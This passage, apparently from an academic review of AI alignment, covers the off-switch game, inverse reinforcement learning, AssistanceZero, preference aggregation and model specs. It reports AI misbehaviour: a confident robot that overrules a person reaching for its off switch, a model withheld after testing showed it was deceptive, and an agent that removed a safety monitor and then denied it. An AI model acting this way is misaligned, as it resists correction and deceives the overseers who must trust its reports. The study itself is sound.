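The limit of 0.3 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead, so with these payoffs it defers only if the person errs less often than it would. A robot that was 99% sure would overrule someone who made a mistake one time in fifty. A robot that was certain of +10 would gain nothing by deferring to an infallible person and would lose 10*e* by deferring to anyone else. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it learns. That is harmless if its confidence is justified, but the game offers no protection against a robot that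 is confident and wrong.

### How a robot could become confident and wrong

In their early work on IRL algorithms in 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell recognized that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A function that assigns zero to everything fits any behavior, since it makes every policy equally good. A Bayesian program can handle much of this ambiguity by keeping all the candidate functions and their probabilities. It doesn't need to choose between two reward functions that recommend the same action. For example, a patient who takes her pills at breakfast may care about taking them with food or at eight o'clock. The difference matters only on a morning when she skips breakfast, and the robot can ask her then.

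Irrationality is a harder problem because behavior depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that observing behavior is not enough to separate the two. A patient who misses half her doses may want them but forget, or she may dislike them and skip them on purpose. A program could even assume that she always does the opposite of what she wants. All these explanations can predict the same behavior, so watching her for longer won't help. Choosing the simplest explanation won't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd ones are about as simple as the right one.

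Asking a person what she prefers helps only if the robot assumes that people mostly mean what they say, because her answer is also behavior that the robot has to interpret. That assumption is sensible, but somebody has to build it in. Russell's machine may not need anyone to give it a list of values, but it still needs a theory of human error. Russell accepts that AI researchers will need psychology and neuroscience to understand how people's actions relate to their preferences.

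The robot's starting probabilities can also mislead it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how well it predicts what happened, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Suppose the designers allowed for only two possibilities, that a nurse's visit bothers the patient by 6 or by 9, but it really bothers her by 30 because a nurse once sent her to hospital against her will. Her refusals will raise the robot's estimate to 9, and nothing she does can raise it further. In the off-switch game, if the call were worthwhile under every hypothesis the robot considered, the robot would act as if it were certain and treat her reaching for the switch as a mistake.

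Designers can reduce this risk by starting with a wider range of hypotheses and having the robot check whether any of them explains what it sees. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot will typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it sees actions that are unlikely under all its hypotheses. This check doesn't help with the patient who hates nurses, because a penalty of 9 explains her refusals quite well.

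### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tested assistance games mainly on toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Only the player sees a blueprint of the house. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

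A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Most of the assistant's early moves were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to test sequences of moves and find the most promising action.

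The assistant also needed simulated players to practice with. Models that assumed players were close to perfectly rational predicted real people's moves poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by combining planning with imitation of five people whose games they had recorded. This partly answers the problem of irrationality, but the method depended on knowing which house each person was trying to build, and nobody has that kind of detailed knowledge of what a patient wants from her life.

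With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or remove from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human helper, much as chatbots do early in their training, built about 3% and reduced the number only to 241.

In a study, sixteen people each did a practice round and then built the same house four times: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

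The study is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behavior and be useful before it is sure of that goal. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no way to ask a question and the player had no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the assistant with the full method behind most chatbots, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They suggest training language models in assistance games too, with a second model judging whether the assistant has completed a task that only the simulated user knows. The judge's understanding of the task would then limit how good the assistant could become.

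### A limit on efficient learning

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked what any efficient learning method could guarantee. In their model, a person and an assistant play many rounds. In each round, the person learns her current preference and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both receive the same reward. The benchmark is the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, one assigning an action to each of her preferences and the other assigning the assistant's response to each of her actions. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10<sup>20</sup> such pairs.

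Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e* of this benchmark, or about 63%, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. (Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate in the off-switch game.) They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The obstacle is computational and would remain even if a single planner chose both policies.

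The 63% is a guarantee for the worst case, and an assistant may do much better on ordinary tasks. Other assumptions in the model make the assistant's task easier. The person must also follow a learning algorithm, and the assistant learns the exact reward after every round, which a care robot would rarely find out. The model also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the assistant does. This assumption would fail if a patient's preferences changed because she came to rely on her robot or to resent it.

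### Russell on perfect alignment

Russell, a coauthor of both papers, does not expect machines to learn people's preferences perfectly. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regrets using the term "alignment" in 2014. He thinks it has led people to believe the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

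These remarks fit Russell's theory, in which a machine with a fixed objective is safe only if the objective is right, while a machine in an assistance game is supposed to be useful even when it is still partly wrong about what people want. According to InternetUA, he also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it alone. Assistance games don't protect people from companies that build their models some other way, so he called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

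## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Learning from people who behave badly

Russell's machine learns what people want from their behavior, which sometimes includes stealing. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, used a simple shop, ShopWorld, to argue that inverse reinforcement learning would pass such behavior on to the machine. A shopper with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to them. They can buy it, leave without it or take it without paying. Getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100.

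Buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, stealing it is worth 60 − 100*p*, so stealing is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.3. If the price rose to 50, that threshold would rise to 0.5. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would learn this by trial and error. Arnold and colleagues argued that a second program, using IRL on the first one's behavior, would learn to shoplift too. They did not run that experiment, but they pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon sounded like a Nazi.

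Tay imitated people, whereas Russell's machine uses their behavior to predict what they want. In the shop, it would learn that the shopper would rather not pay and that the shopkeeper wants the money. Because it serves both, the shopper's success would give it no reason to steal.

That answers the objection about copying, but the machine could still reach the wrong verdict. If it adds up everyone's preferences and treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, the 30 dollars a thief saves cancel out the 30 the shopkeeper loses. If a shopper with no money values the trinket at 60 dollars, and the shopkeeper values it at 30 and would never notice the theft, taking it adds 30 to the total, unless it harms other people by more than that. People also prefer to live among honest neighbors, so the machine may well decide against theft. But it has to estimate these effects correctly, which a machine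 with a rule against stealing doesn't need to do.

Training a machine on people's judgments instead of their conduct keeps it from imitating thieves, but people's judgments may not fit any moral theory. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose whether a self-driving car that can no longer brake in time should stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. For each of 200 scenarios, they marked the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians as the correct utilitarian choice. Two people from a college, neither of whom had studied ethics, then compared pairs of actions and picked the one they thought more ethical. A model of their choices supplied 70% of the program's reward, and fixed safety terms supplied the rest.

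After training on 160 scenarios, the program made the utilitarian choice in 42.5% of the other 40. In about half, it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had favored, over the fewest casualties. Without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the program had learned how people practice ethics rather than how philosophers define it.

A training failure could also explain much of this. The program never swerved left, although that was the correct choice in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously lead it to avoid the left but not the right. Mbrice and colleagues also found that their model of the raters had fitted noise in the feedback. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, since 90.3% is not a possible score on 40 scenarios. Two raters are also too few to show what people in general prefer.

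Mbrice and colleagues cited stronger evidence from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who found in 2016 that people favor utilitarian outcomes in the abstract but resist them when they or their families are at risk. A machine could therefore learn one standard from what people approve of and another from the cars they buy, and behavior alone cannot settle which it should follow.

### Norms that depend on what happened before

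Arnold and colleagues also argued that a reward function may be unable to represent a norm even if everyone follows it. Their example has three abstract states, which could stand for a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom. The robot's state records only which room it is in. One norm requires a robot in the kitchen to go into the hall and then to the bedroom. Another requires a robot in the bedroom to go into the hall and then not return to the bedroom. The right move from the hall therefore alternates between going to the bedroom and going to the kitchen.

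For any reward function over these states and actions, at least one best policy always makes the same move in the hall, so no such function can make alternating better than every fixed policy. Arnold and colleagues calculated that a fixed policy fails half the time, which is correct if one compares its choices with each move of a robot that follows the norms. A robot running the fixed policy on its own does worse. If it always turns toward the bedroom, it goes back and forth between the bedroom and the hall and breaks a norm on every trip after the first. Tossing a coin in the hall would reduce its failures to half the time.

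The problem can be solved with one bit of memory that records which room the robot came from. The hall then becomes two states, each with one right move. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that IRL does not identify what the robot should remember, so something else has to. Recording the robot's whole history would not help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned.

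This objection to basic IRL is sound, but later methods have weakened it. AssistanceZero's neural network takes the history of the game as input and learns which parts matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends reward machines, which change the reward according to what has happened so far. The Andersons' programs have a similar limitation, since GenEth can take a broken promise into account only if an ethicist lists it as a feature.

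Memory does not help with choices that people cannot rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a country where they would be secure but have no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option but also not consider them equally good, so a slightly higher income in one country would not settle the choice. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

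### Explicit norms with learned rewards

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the machine stores norms as logical statements and learns rewards for everything else. It first finds the actions that best satisfy the norms, then chooses the one with the highest reward. In their example, a robot on a three-by-three grid can finish in either of two corners. One corner is easier to reach and may have a higher reward, but a norm forbids it, so the robot learns to reach the other. In ShopWorld, a norm against leaving with unpaid goods would rule out theft whatever the chance of getting caught.

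Temporal logic, which can express "always" and "next", can represent norms about sequences, such as the one about the kitchen and the bedroom. Programmers don't have to write all of these norms themselves. Arnold and colleagues suggested that a machine could translate spoken instructions into logic or infer a norm from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior, much as the Andersons' programs infer principles from verdicts.

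But norms can conflict. During a drought, for instance, opening a fire hydrant to cool children in a heat wave would break emergency water restrictions. A machine that has to satisfy its norms "as far as possible" needs a weight for each one, and Ross left the weighing to intuition.

Arnold and colleagues also wanted explicit norms so that a machine could account for its actions. A robot waiting in line might explain that it wants a ticket, or that this is how lines work, and neither explanation describes how it learned to stand there. They argued that people judge an action partly by the agent's intentions and by what it would have done in other circumstances. One robot might call a nurse for a person in pain while another holds the person's hand, and both would be following the norm of attending to someone who is suffering. They also argued that IRL contains no explicit norm or inference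 that people could examine and change after a mistake.

That criticism is too strong for Russell's machine, which could report its estimate of what a patient prefers and how certain the estimate is, so the patient could correct it. But the machine could not cite a norm unless its designers added one.

An explanation also has to be true, and a language model's fluent explanation may not be. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In the hybrid, a person can check the robot's explanation by comparing the norm it cites with the norm that restricted its choices.

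### Whether preferences are the right target

Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor later argued, in *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020), that utility functions, goals and preferences are convenient for computation but have no ethical significance in themselves. They concluded that people can be assured of the safety of human-level or superintelligent machines only if the machines embody something like virtue or moral character. But there is no agreed test for virtue in a machine, and a machine with a firm character and mistaken convictions might resist correction more than one that was unsure what people wanted.

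Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. A patient who refuses a nurse's visit may want privacy or may dislike that nurse. Either reason explains the refusal, but only the dislike suggests she would welcome a different nurse. Russell could reply that a complete ranking of possible futures already includes her answer about every nurse. That is true in principle, but a robot sees only a few of her choices and has to guess the rest, which is easier if it knows her reasons.

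Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available. For example, a woman who has gone without visitors for years may stop wanting any. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while dealing with a machine. If alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, a robot counts as aligned even if it makes its patient easier to please by teaching her to expect less.

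A machine could instead aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. This works if she changes her mind because she learns something, but not if years of isolation have changed what she values. Designers would then have to decide which influences on her preferences are legitimate. Russell recognizes that changing preferences are a problem for his approach, as are preferences for harming other people. Designers who tell a machine to ignore a sadist's pleasure are giving it a moral principle that it could not have learned just by satisfying preferences.

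Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed aligning each machine with standards suited to its role. A good assistant would stay uncertain about what a person wants, as in an assistance game. It would leave hard choices to that person, give their deeper values priority over passing requests, and refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which is easier than ranking all possible outcomes because they would not have to agree on everything they value. They might still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested using norms that people would accept under suitable conditions, but someone would have to predict those norms and could get them wrong.

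### Adding up several people's preferences

A robot that serves a whole care home cannot give everyone their first choice. One answer is to maximize the sum of the residents' utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values an outcome. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this in 1955. His theorem implies that the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities if every person and the machine have preferences consistent enough to represent with expected utilities, everyone holds the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever all the people prefer. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for giving everyone equal weight.

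Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that people's preferences meet these conditions, because some options seem impossible to rank. They also saw no general way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, although some cases are clear, such as one person's severe illness mattering more than another's discomfort from wearing a mask. They argued too that no computer could maximize the sum for all of humanity and that no developer would have an incentive to build a machine that tried. These last two objections are much weaker against a robot that chooses the evening's entertainment than against a single machine that runs the world.

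People would try to influence even that robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell coauthored, describes a robot that people first show what they like and that then acts for the group. Suppose three residents each choose the entertainment for one evening, and the robot then adopts the most popular choice, breaking ties at random. One resident values a film at 0.5, cards at 0.4 and music at 0.1. Of the other two, one chooses cards and the other chooses music. If she chooses the film, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she pretends to prefer cards, they win, and she gets 0.4.

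By pretending, she loses 0.1 on her own evening and gains about 0.07 on each evening that the robot decides, so pretending benefits her overall only if the robot decides at least twice. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a long enough period of demonstrations removes the incentive to mislead in a voting game of this kind, as long as each person's favorite is clearly better than their second choice. During that period, though, the robot carries out individual wishes rather than what is best for the group.

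Fickinger and colleagues applied a theorem from voting theory to show that, if the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a predictable method can prevent strategic behavior only by restricting the robot to two outcomes or letting one person decide. In a simulation, they also found that a person whose preferences conflicted with someone else's could do better by giving a misleading demonstration than an honest one, though an honest demonstration was best when the two people's preferences overlapped.

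Even honest choices may not be enough, because they don't show how strongly people feel. Two of three residents might slightly prefer a film that the third finds unbearable. A robot that sees only their favorites would show the film every night.

### Written principles and human judgments in language models

The companies that make today's language models combine written principles with training on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out that these people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. Their judgments therefore resemble those of the Andersons' ethicists more than the behavior that Russell's machine observes.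 Anthropic's constitutional AI also has a model criticize and revise its own answers using written principles, then trains it on the revisions.

OpenAI sets out its principles in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a user may ask for a mocking description of themselves, but not for help making a bomb. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

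Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict, much like Ross's duties. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic's approach is closer to what Wallach and Vallor proposed.

MedEthEx applies its learned principle directly, so anyone who knows the scores can work out the answer. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are written in ordinary language that readers can dispute, but training only makes a network more likely to follow them, so readers cannot work out from the text what the model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

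These models learn from training when to ask a question, whereas the robot in an assistance game calculates when asking is worthwhile. The models also have to follow some rules whatever their users prefer. The Spec also says that a model should not be one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. In the off-switch game, a sufficiently confident robot overrules a person who makes mistakes, but GPT is supposed to accept being shut down however confident it is.

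OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It reasons that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. But it recognizes that deciding what is helpful and safe already involves value judgments, and that greater intelligence alone would not tell a model how to make them.
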